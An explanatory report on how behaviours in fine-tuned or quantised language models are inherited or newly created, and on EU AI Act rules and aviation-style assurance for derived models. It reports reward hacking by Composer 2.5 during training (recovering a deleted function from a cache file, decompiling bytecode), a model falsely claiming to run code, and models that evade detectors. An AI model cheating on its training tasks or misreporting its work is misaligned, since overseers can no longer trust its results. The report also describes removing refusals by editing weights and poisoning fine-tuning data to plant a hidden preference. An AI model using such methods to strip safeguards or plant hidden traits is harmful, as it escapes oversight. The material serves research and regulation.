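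Safety training can weaken in the same way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that three chat models became substantially more willing to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Their harmfulness scores rose to between 0.20 and 0.30, while versions from which the researchers had pruned some weights before fine-tuning scored between 0.04 and 0.15. Since removing existing weights reduced the problem, the harmful answers probably depended at least partly on something already in the models.

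Fine-tuning can even restore a behaviour that someone has removed by editing the weights directly. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, worked with five chat models. They found the direction, d, in which a model's activations shift when it is about to refuse a request, then changed the weight matrices that could produce such a shift:

W′ = W − ddᵀW

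If d is (1, 0), for example, a layer that would have output (3, 2) now outputs (0, 2). On 100 harmful requests, the average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a general-purpose question-and-answer dataset, and the rate rose to 61%.

Training reversed only about 0.4% of the edit on average. The models now refused through another mechanism, so confirming that the edit was still in place would not have told an inspector whether it still worked. About one training example in 1,000 was a refusal. A different kind of training, which rewarded good answers to another set of prompts, left the refusal rate at 7%. The quick return of refusals suggests that the models had kept the ability to refuse, but the experiment can't rule out that they relearned it from the few refusals in the training data, because it didn't include a model that had never refused.

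A direct test for other languages would take a disposition that fine-tuning had removed in one language and look for it in another. Luo and colleagues' bilingual experiment does not test this, because it removed French itself rather than a behaviour in French. The dental firm could run such a test by putting the same 200 questions about prices, in English and Portuguese, to both the customer-service model and its own assistant. If refusal rates started out similar in both languages but fine-tuning lowered only the English rate, the refusals would have survived in Portuguese.

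The evidence that suppressed behaviours return on long or unfamiliar tasks is indirect. Gemma's distress after several turns and Qwen's false claims about running code show that short, routine tests can miss a disposition. But no one had tried to remove either behaviour before it was found, so neither case shows a suppressed behaviour returning. The behaviours that Kane and colleagues planted, which depended on a single clause in the prompt, have the same limitation.

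For altered weights, the clearest case is still R1 1776, whose refusals returned after quantisation to 8 bits for reasons that remain uncertain.

### Behaviour that fine-tuning creates

An unexpected behaviour in a derivative model isn't necessarily inherited. Betley et al. (2025) reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming. He et al. reproduced the effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Asked eight open-ended questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 29.5% of the time, such as suggesting that a bored user try expired medicines. The effect was weak in the smaller Qwen3-4B, so the outcome depends on the base model as well as the data.

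In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained some models on incorrect advice about health, careers or cars, and others on answers to similar questions written in a malicious character. The malicious character carried over to other subjects, while incorrect advice produced almost no malice. The models with the malicious character also kept their scores on a general knowledge test. Su and colleagues conclude that these models had learned a character, not just a collection of mistakes.

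Fine-tuning data can give a model a strange preference without looking suspicious. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 8,747 innocuous-looking examples built to carry a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan. The share of answers naming him as the model's favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. Neither a keyword search nor a review by another language model had flagged the data. If the dental firm used examples like these, it could create a strange preference from its own data and wrongly blame the customer-service company.

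Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour is entirely new. For their experiment, Hahm and colleagues drew on the hypothesis that pretraining gives a model many possible characters and fine-tuning selects one. On that view, fine-tuning on insecure code brings out a malicious character that the model learned from stories and forum posts, so the behaviour is partly inherited. If so, filling the pretraining data with depictions of well-behaved AI systems might help. Tice and colleagues tried this and found that it did not protect their models against the effect Betley and colleagues discovered. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, but the malicious characters could have come from other text in the same data.

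Fine-tuning can also suppress a behaviour durably. He and colleagues developed a method that starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. They applied it to the model that had learned from insecure code, then trained the model on up to 18,000 more examples of the same code. Its rate of harmful answers stayed below 2%. When the model had received ordinary corrective training instead, the same further training raised the rate to almost 15%. But ordinary correction of Qwen3-4B's cheating held up better than the new method against 2,000 new examples of cheating.

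### Telling inherited behaviour from new behaviour

Suppose the booking assistant starts advising patients against getting a second opinion, though nothing in the firm's conversations mentions second opinions. The firm can test the customer-service model it started from. But if that model doesn't give such advice, the test won't show whether the firm's data created the behaviour or brought out something dormant, as the science lessons did in Ducky's case.

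To separate these, the firm needs a control. It fine-tunes an unrelated base model of similar size on the same 5,000 conversations with the same settings, then asks all the models the same questions.

| Base model | Base after fine-tuning | Another base after the same fine-tuning | Most likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the behaviour | Shows it | Does not | Inherited |
| Does not | Shows it | Shows it | The fine-tuning data |
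| Does not | Shows it | Does not | Something dormant in the base that the data brought out |
| Shows the behaviour | Does not | Does not | Inherited, then suppressed or removed |

Real results will be rates and not a simple yes or no, so the firm should also test the second base before fine-tuning. Let b and d be the rates in the original base and its derivative, and let c₀ and c₁ be the corresponding rates for the control. The part of the change that is specific to the original base is:

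(d − b) − (c₁ − c₀)

Suppose the advice against second opinions appears in 1% of answers from both bases before fine-tuning, then in 20% from the assistant and 18% from the fine-tuned control. The assistant's rate has risen 2 percentage points more than the control's. With 200 answers from each model, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the firm has no evidence that its base responds differently to fine-tuning and should examine its own data. If the control's rate is instead 2% after fine-tuning, the difference is 18 points with a standard error of about 3, which suggests that the base is responsible. The firm should also repeat the training a few times, because two runs on identical data can differ.

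The firm can do all this without seeing anyone else's training data. The control is the weak point, because two bases from different companies differ in much more than the disposition in question, and a difference in size or vocabulary could change the result. Both bases may also have the disposition, because the companies trained on the same web pages or on answers from the same teacher model. The behaviour would then appear in both derivatives, and the firm could wrongly conclude that its own data had created it. A second control from a third model family would reduce that risk.

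Researchers can build much better controls than a firm that downloads a finished model, because the firm can't obtain a copy with one part of its training left out. Hahm and colleagues used two copies of the same model, only one of which had been trained on the documents, so nothing else could explain the difference between them. Tice and colleagues did the equivalent for pretraining, which took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for each model.

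The last row of the table needs a further test, because the answers look the same whether a behaviour was suppressed or removed. The firm could use Kane and colleagues' method to find out whether its assistant still has the disposition to refuse questions about prices. It would train a small fraction of the weights on examples of such refusals, in both the assistant and the fine-tuned control. If the assistant learned to refuse with far fewer adjustable weights than the control, the disposition was probably still there. Kane and colleagues developed the method on hidden behaviours, not on ones a later developer had tried to train away, so someone would first have to check that it works on models where the answer is known.

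## Cursor's Composer 2 and the rules on when a modified model must be assessed again

A tester can't find out whether a model inherited a behaviour without knowing which model it was built from. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor with built-in AI, launched the coding model Composer 2 without naming its base model. Within a day, a developer found an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

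Cursor had permission to use Kimi K2.5. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was "a miss", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). When Composer 2.5 came out that May, Cursor named Kimi K2.5 as its base from the start.

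According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute (the amount of calculation used in training) behind the final model. That share matters legally because the European Commission uses compute to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

### What Cursor checked

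Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which came out later in March, names Kimi K2.5 and explains why Cursor chose it. Cursor compared it with two other openly released models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi scored highest on coding questions, with 83.2%, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did better on the other two tests, which measured how well a model could reconstruct a file after many edits and predict Cursor's own code. Cursor picked Kimi because it performed well overall and ran efficiently on the company's infrastructure. None of the three tests concerned safety or political censorship.

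When choosing a base model, Cursor ignored benchmarks of coding agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, because later training can drastically change how well a model does such tasks. That was sensible, but for the same reason, a safety test of Kimi K2.5 as an agent would be a poor guide to how Composer 2 behaves as one.

Cursor first continued the pretraining on mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and the training made its more successful actions more likely. On CursorBench, the company's own test, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3.

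Cursor watched for odd behaviour during training. For example, the model would start leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. It also tested whether Composer 2 followed instructions, coped with interruptions, and left the code alone when a user had only asked a question. It ran evaluations during training on a fixed copy of the production system, so it avoided Perplexity's mistake of testing one version of a model and serving another. But the report describes no test of political censorship or of how the model responds to harmful requests.

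New training can also create problems that no test of the base model would show. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor gave the model exercises that required it to rewrite a missing feature, and the model found ways to cheat. In one case it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered a deleted function signature from it. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools.

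### What testers knew about Kimi

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested a closely related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. It asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to that of an updated DeepSeek-R1, and 7% in English. The model showed little censorship in Spanish or Arabic.

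Cursor did not use Kimi K2 Thinking, so these figures are a reason to test Kimi K2.5 but cannot replace that test. An independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5 came out in April 2026, too late to inform the launch of Composer 2. Even official tests can leave out censorship. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a later Moonshot model, covers only hacking and related skills.

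Political topics can come up in coding work. Suppose a developer asks Composer 2, in Chinese, to add a timeline of 1989 to a museum's website. If the model inherited a disposition like that of Kimi K2 Thinking, the timeline might leave out the Tiananmen protests, and tests in English could easily miss this behavior.

Cursor's training was so extensive that it may have removed any such disposition. Luo and colleagues' small bilingual model, for example, lost its French completely. But training on code is unlikely to change a model's answers about Taiwan.

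Nobody appears to have published a safety or censorship test of Composer 2. The published comparisons concern coding. For example, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivals GPT-5.5 at a lower price. Anyone with access to Cursor could test for censorship by asking Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, the same questions in Chinese and English.

### The one-third rule

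The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the Act doesn't say who is responsible after another company fine-tunes the model, or what kind of modification creates a new model.

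The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) try to fill that gap. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is compute:

compute for the modification / compute for the original model > 1/3

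If a company doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, it uses a fixed figure instead. Freshfields, another law firm, reports this figure as a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Systemic risk here means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

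For Composer 2, Robinson's estimate is enough. If the base accounts for a quarter of the total, Cursor's training accounts for three quarters:

0.75 / 0.25 = 3

That is nine times the threshold. Cursor would have stayed below it only if the base had accounted for at least three quarters of the total, so the estimate could be well off without changing the result. The Decoder reports Robinson's figure as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which would make the ratio even higher, because Cursor's reinforcement learning would be added to its share. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share for Composer 2.5 at 85%, a ratio of about 5.7.

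### What a new provider has to do

Crossing the threshold does not, in itself, oblige a company to test its model for inherited behaviour. According to the European Commission, the ordinary duties of a provider are to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information about the model to companies that build it into their products;
- adopt a copyright policy;
- publish a summary of the training content;
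- appoint a representative in the EU, if the company is based elsewhere.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its changes and the new training data. For Composer 2, this would cover Cursor's code and coding tasks but not the earlier training that shaped how Kimi K2.5 responds to questions about Taiwan.

Moonshot may be exempt from some of its own duties for Kimi K2.5. The Commission excuses providers of free and open-source models from documenting them for the authorities and for other companies, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the architecture and use, under a licence that allows anyone to use, change and share the model. According to the European Open Source AI Index, Kimi K2.5 comes with a modified version of a common open-source licence. Whether it qualifies depends on the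 modifications. If it does, Cursor has to document its own training, but no one has to document Moonshot's training for Cursor. Moonshot would still have to publish a summary of its training content.

The Index also found no training code and no copy of the model from before Moonshot fine-tuned it, so Cursor couldn't trace an inherited behaviour further back than Kimi K2.5.

Tests become compulsory if a model has systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Composer 2 could fall into this group because of the combined compute. If the base is a quarter of the total, the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP once the base passes 2.5 × 10²⁴. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its roughly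 one trillion weights at a time, so:

2.5 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 32 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ tokens

Composer 2 would therefore exceed the limit if Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on more than about 13 trillion tokens and the Commission combines the two companies' compute. Even then, the evaluations would have to address systemic risks, and a month missing from a museum timeline might not count as one.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

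The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 are too recent to qualify for this extension. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed some of the Act's other requirements to 2027 and 2028.

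The guidelines are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also says that each case needs its own assessment.

Cursor could also argue that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained it only on code and that it wouldn't be able to write poems or help with taxes. That is hard to reconcile with the technical report, which says Cursor started from a strong general-purpose model and continued its pretraining on a mix dominated by code. Composer 2 may well be bad at poems, but it probably retains some of Kimi K2.5's knowledge of other subjects.

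Under the guidelines, a model that generates language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train generally counts as general-purpose unless it can do only a narrow range of tasks. An earlier consultation document gave coding-only models as an example of this exception. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, object that hospitals, banks and cars all run on code, so a model that writes code can cause harm in all of them. They would treat a coding model as narrow only if it were limited to something like correcting syntax or completing lines in one language. Their argument seems right for Composer 2, which can carry out whole projects.

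### Small changes in compute, large changes in behaviour

The one-third rule has several advantages. A company can work out in advance whether it will exceed the threshold, and regulators don't have to argue about which behaviours matter. The high threshold also lets most developers fine-tune models without taking on a provider's duties, as the Commission wants.

But compute is a weak guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 15 trillion tokens, and somebody else fine-tunes all its weights on 6,000 examples of insecure code with 500 tokens each. The model is the same size in both cases, so the ratio of compute is roughly the ratio of tokens:

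3 million / 15 trillion = 1 / 5 million

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, but that fine-tuning would need well over a million times as much compute to reach the threshold. Quantisation uses hardly any compute, yet R1 1776 went back to refusing questions about Taiwan after it was quantised.

Training can also use a lot of compute while changing the weights only slightly. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute is used to generate attempts at a task. Cursor sent updated weights to its servers after every training step and found that the changes from each step compressed to a few gigabytes, for a model with a trillion weights. At 8 bits per weight, the whole model would be about 1,000 gigabytes. Thousands of small steps can add up to a large change, but the amount of compute doesn't show whether they did.

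### Measuring the change in behaviour

An alternative is to compare how the original and modified models behave. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) study ways to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They accept that no objective line separates a modified model from a new one, and leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

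Their preferred method gives each model a capability profile, which records how difficult a task it can handle in each of four cognitive domains. The distance between the profiles is the sum of the differences. If the original scores 3, 3, 4 and 2 and the modified model scores 4, 3, 3 and 2, then:

distance = 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose a sum because it tracks successive modifications. If two rounds of fine-tuning each raise the same score by 1, the total distance is 2. A measure of only the largest single difference would better detect one dramatic change, but it could miss many moderate ones.

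A second method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the method corrects for the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than independent models would reach. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions with four options each, including 20 on Chinese politics. The original model gets all 20 wrong and the modified one gets them all right, but they choose the same answers to the other 980. If 790 of those shared answers are correct, the models' accuracies are 79% and 81%, and the expected agreement is:

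0.79 × 0.81 + (0.21 × 0.19) / 3 ≈ 0.653

The second term covers cases in which both models would pick the same wrong option by chance. The similarity is then:

(0.980 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.94

By this measure the models are almost identical, but on the 20 political questions alone, the similarity is 0. The result depends on which questions the assessor chooses, and an assessor who doesn't suspect censorship probably won't include many about Taiwan.

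Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles partly because comparing answers requires either a narrow test or an impractically large one. But capability profiles are even more likely to miss inherited dispositions. Perplexity's fine-tuning stopped nearly all of R1 1776's censorship at full precision but hardly changed its benchmark scores, so a capability profile would probably have treated the model as unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave its design to future work.

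Measuring behaviour is also expensive, so they considered cheaper proxies such as the cost of the modification, the compute and the amount and variety of new data. No one yet knows how well these predict changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments to find out. For quantisation, researchers would compress several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and measure how much each profile changed. If the number of bits reliably predicted the size of the change, regulators could set a limit in bits. Masud and Shefa's panda experiment suggests that this may not work for dispositions, because the number of bits didn't determine the effect.

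Alternatively, the original developer could establish how much fine-tuning its model can take before its behaviour changes too much, and cover that range in the first assessment. The AI Act allows something similar for high-risk systems that keep learning while in use, if the provider planned for the changes and assessed them beforehand. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that could set such limits for fine-tuning, and doubt one will appear soon.

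### Adding a judgement about consequences

Hacker and Holweg keep the compute threshold but don't rely on it alone. They first consider treating every fine-tuning run as a substantial modification unless tests show that the risks haven't materially changed. This would fit the AI Act's focus on risk, but they think it would burden small companies that lack the staff or expertise for such tests.

Their compromise is a "compute and consequence scanning" test. A company becomes a provider if its modification exceeds the one-third threshold, or if a structured review finds that it could introduce major risks. The review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which people list the ways something could fail, then rank each by how severe it would be, how often it might happen and how easily someone would notice it.

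Hacker and Holweg apply the test to several cases. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually create no new duties. Fine-tuning on hate speech would create them, however little compute it took. So would fine-tuning on news reports about alleged crimes, because the model might start accusing real people of them. The test also covers changes that involve no training. A company that connected a model to its ordinary document archive wouldn't normally become a provider, but one that connected it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might.

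The review also determines which duties apply. If a modification could significantly increase an ordinary risk, the company takes on the documentation duties. The stricter duties, including evaluation, apply only if the modification affects systemic risk.

This is a clear improvement when someone can foresee a modification's dangers. An engineer who saw 6,000 examples of insecure code would know something might go wrong, even without guessing that the model might recommend expired medicines. The review is much less useful when the data look harmless, like the examples that gave Qwen3-14B its preference for Ronald Reagan or the science lessons that brought out Ducky's hidden trait.

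| Modification | More than a third of the original compute? | Likely change in capability profile | Likely result of a consequence review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 | Yes, about nine times the threshold | Large, at least in coding | New provider on compute alone |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | No | Small | Risk found |
| Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data with a hidden preference | No | Small | Risk missed |
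| Quantising R1 1776 to 8 bits | No | Small | Risk missed, unless the reviewers know about earlier relapses |

Change impact analysis in aviation also relies on engineers' judgement, but engineers can trace a change through the code to everything it affects. Reviewers of a fine-tuned model have only the data and the intended use to examine, so they also need tests of the finished model. Hacker and Holweg recommend that the original developer test the base model in general use and that the company modifying it test the new version in the setting where people will use it.

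They also suggest keeping the base model so that testers can work out who is responsible for a fault. If the base model behaves well under standard tests, they think it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification. That is often fair, but it would have been wrong in Ducky's case, where the trait was dormant in the base model.

A company that counts as the new provider may also be liable for harm the model causes. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company whose modification is substantial should count as the manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Companies that make less substantial modifications may still face claims under general tort law. Liability gives a company a reason to test a derivative model even when the AI Act doesn't require it, though only for harms that somebody notices and can trace to the model.

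### When the original developer changes its own model

The one-third rule applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, because it counts as part of the same model's life cycle. If Moonshot had done all of Cursor's training itself, quadrupling the total compute, the result would legally still have been Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot would have had to keep that model's documentation up to date.

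A chain of companies could also stay below the threshold. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% as much compute as went into the version it received. Total compute grows to 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2 times the starting amount. If "original model" means the version each company received, none of them becomes a provider. If it means the first model in the chain, the second company exceeds the threshold because its modification uses 39% as much compute as that first model did.

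AI laboratories have set their own rules for models they develop further. A 2024 Anthropic policy, since replaced, required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning. Anthropic's compute threshold was three times the Commission's, which is equivalent to a total of 1.33 times the original compute. With four times the compute of its base model, Composer 2 would have been exactly at Anthropic's threshold.

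The six-month limit covered a case that compute thresholds miss, where a developer makes many small changes and none seems to justify a new assessment. It would not have helped with a single bad fine-tuning run, because a developer can train a model on 6,000 examples in an afternoon.

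## What equivalent assurance would require of a fine-tuned model

A rule about when to reassess a modified model doesn't specify what evidence the assessment needs. Suppose a company that maintains regional airliners wants to use a model to draft work instructions. When a mechanic reports a fault, such as a worn brake unit, the model drafts the repair steps from the relevant pages of the manufacturer's manual. A licensed engineer checks the draft against the manual and signs it before any mechanic uses it.

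The company downloads an openly released language model with 30 billion weights, fine-tunes it on 8,000 of its own past instructions, quantises it to 8 bits and runs it on its own computers. While testing the base model, the company notices that when a manual page is missing, the model makes up a plausible tightening torque for a bolt, which is dangerous. The company adds 300 training examples in which the draft leaves the value blank and includes a request for the page, and the guessing seems to stop.

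DO-178C covers airborne software, so it wouldn't apply to this drafting tool. But a wrong torque value can still cause an accident, and aviation's requirements for reused software are a useful guide to what the company would need to know about its model.

| What aviation asks of reused software | Nearest equivalent for the model | Evidence available today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: the exact code, compiler and settings | The exact weights, precision, prompt and serving software | File fingerprints; tests on the 8-bit copy | Very little, if the company runs the model itself |
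| Provenance: traceable development records | Records of every stage of training | The company's own data; the base model's published documentation; lineage tests | Most of the base model's training data |
| History: problem reports and similar past use | Reports from the base model's other users | Scattered public reports; a trial alongside normal work | A list of users and a count of uses |
| Change impact: a trace from each change to what it affects | A comparison of the base and derivative models | Differences in answers, token probabilities and activations | Proof that any part is unaffected |
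| Unneeded functions: dead code removed, deactivated code unable to run | Unwanted dispositions removed or blocked | Restricted inputs; checks on outputs; repeated tests | A way to delete a disposition |
| Recovered requirements: rebuilt from the code and compared with the system's | A description of what the model does | Tests against the manual; audits; partial findings about internals | A complete description |
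| Limits on use: isolation, monitors, a lower software level | Narrow tasks, automatic checks, human approval | Measured error rates for drafts and for engineers | Evidence about rare errors that get past every check |

### The exact model in use

The company can almost fully meet the demand for identity. It computes a fingerprint for the weights, the tokeniser and any adapter. A fingerprint is a short code that will almost certainly change if even one weight does. The company also records the precision, the standing instructions in every prompt, the edition of the manual, and the software that runs the model.

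Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, used similar fingerprints to track the data for a runway detector. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, and built the detector on publicly available pretrained weights. All three accept quantisation because the conversion gives the same result every time and they measure final performance on the converted model. The maintenance company should likewise run its acceptance tests on the 8-bit copy, because quantisation can change a model's behaviour, as it did with R1 1776.

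A company that rents its model from a cloud service has less control. Câmara warns that the same base model can behave differently through another access point, because many safeguards are programs separate from the model. He recommends that buyers repeat their tests if the access point changes. One of his tests is to ask the same business question in ten fresh sessions and count the different answers. If ten drafts of one brake change contain two different torques, the company has a fault that a fingerprint can't detect.

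### Where the model came from

The company knows the aircraft, the manual edition and the signing engineer for each of its own 8,000 instructions. For the base model, it probably has only a model card, a short document a developer publishes with a model.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a fuller "Safety Card" with a section on the model's heritage, which each later developer would extend. A company that fine-tuned the model would mark which parts of the card still held and which needed new evaluation, and would test for lost safety even after seemingly minor changes. The proposed minimum is a spot check of key safety scenarios, far less than aviation requires after a modification.

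A card also depends on each developer filling it in. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that people can repeatedly download, modify and re-upload an open model, and that attribution weakens at each step. Nothing ensures that anyone evaluates these derivatives before use. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of safety loss in publicly shared fine-tuned models with 1–2 billion weights, deliberately included models whose cards had no safety notes, but its selection still favoured publicly documented models, so it may overstate how well developers keep records.

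Lineage tests can fill some of the gaps. Câmara suggests asking the seller for the base family, licence and training cutoff, then checking the answers against public configuration files. If the company suspects a particular ancestor and has both sets of weights, it can compare them. Nearly identical weights would indicate shared ancestry, because two models trained from separate random starting points wouldn't have them. But the comparison can miss a teacher model whose answers were used to train the base model, and no lineage test recovers the training data, for which only the base model's developer can supply records.

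### How the base model behaved elsewhere

Unlike the supplier of a reusable avionics component, the developer of an open model generally doesn't know who is using it. The company can search public reports for faults in the base model, but it can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody has counted the uses that went well.

The maintenance company can at least sort the reports by type. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, plots incidents involving AI agents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user intended and how deceptive it was. The company would need different categories, such as invented values, missing steps and misplaced warnings. Even a large collection of reports might contain little about jobs like its own, and many good answers about unrelated subjects, such as holidays, would be weak evidence about brake repairs.

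The company can get better evidence by building its own history. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a shadow phase, in which an application runs alongside ordinary work without influencing it. The engineers would write instructions as before while the model drafted the same jobs in the background, and somebody would compare the results. At 40 jobs a day, the company would have 5,000 comparisons after 125 working days, with the same mix of jobs as its real work. This is close to what aviation means by service history, though it applies only to the version of the model the company tried.

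### What the fine-tuning changed

The company can't trace its change the way an avionics engineer would. Fine-tuning may have changed every weight, and the model uses most or all of its weights for every draft, so no part of the model is clearly unaffected. The nearest substitute is model diffing, or comparing a model before and after a change.

One method compares models using only their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, another language model listed the differences between the two answers. The researchers grouped similar differences, had a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, and recorded which of the two models showed the behaviour more often.

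This approach was competitive with a more elaborate one based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activations into features people may be able to interpret. The elaborate method passes both models' answers through a third model and looks for features that appear more often in one model's answers than in the other's. The result helps the maintenance company because the simpler method requires no expertise in network internals. But a difference that appears on one prompt in 5,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 prompts.

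Comparing the models' internal numbers can reveal changes that rarely appear in the output. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token, and reports that these can show what fine-tuning changed, even on unrelated text. Suppose both models are continuing a sentence about the weather. The base model gives the word "torque" a probability of 0.01%, and the derivative gives it 0.4%. The derivative would produce "torque" at that point only about four times in 1,000 attempts, but comparing the probabilities reveals a fortyfold increase without repeated sampling. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found traces of specialised fine-tuning in the activations, which a model computes before the probabilities.

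These methods would help the company find side effects of its own training. They are much less useful for finding inherited dispositions, because the comparison may show nothing unusual when both models share a habit, such as guessing torques. The company therefore has to test the derivative against its intended behavior as well as against the base model. If the derivative has stopped guessing, the limited fine-tuning used by Kane and colleagues might show whether the disposition is still there.

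*When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that after a change, evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. Claims about the model's outputs need new evidence whenever the model changes materially. After an update, the company could keep its marking rules and its findings about how carefully engineers read drafts, but it would have to generate and mark new drafts.

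### Functions the company does not need

The base model can also write poems, discuss politics and give legal advice. The company can't delete these functions the way it could delete dead code.

But it can make them harder to reach. If mechanics choose the aircraft and the job from a list, they can't use those fields to request a poem. The mechanic's description of the fault and the manual pages are still free text, however. One of Câmara's tests checks whether the system obeys an instruction hidden in a document. For the maintenance company, a manufacturer's bulletin might contain an instruction to disregard an earlier procedure, which the model might wrongly apply to the whole job.

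Training a function away is less reliable than blocking it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that unlearning may remove a visible behaviour but leave an influence that resurfaces after paraphrasing or further fine-tuning. It also warns that merging adapters may invalidate the safety assumptions under which each was evaluated. If the company trained one adapter for brakes and another for landing gear, it would have to test the combination as a new model.

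To test whether the model guesses torque values, the company should deliberately leave out manual pages and check the drafts. It should repeat the test after quantisation, after any later fine-tuning, and in every language its mechanics use. An ordinary program that blocks any torque value not found on the supplied manual pages would give stronger protection, even if the model still tended to guess. But the program would accept a value that belonged to a different bolt, and it wouldn't detect a missing step.

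### Recovering requirements from a finished model

The company can write its main requirements directly from the manufacturer's manual, so it doesn't have to recover them from the model. Every torque must match the manual, every warning must come before the step it applies to, and no step may be missing. Tests based on these requirements avoid the mistake in the low-fuel example, where the tests came from the faulty code.

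The manual doesn't describe what else the model might do. To investigate that, the maintenance company can use alignment audits, which look for unwanted dispositions, and interpretability, which studies how a network produces its outputs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that stress-test a model. It also discusses whether test results carry over to real use and whether a model can tell that it is being tested. The company can run fixed tests and audits and monitor its own use of the model, but it can't monitor the base model's training, which has already happened.

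Interpretability methods recover only fragments of how a model works. The route that Fetterman found in a security model only partly explained the model's verdicts, so a requirement based on that route alone would be incomplete. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports broader weaknesses, including interpretations that assume the wrong structure and detectors that a model learns to evade.

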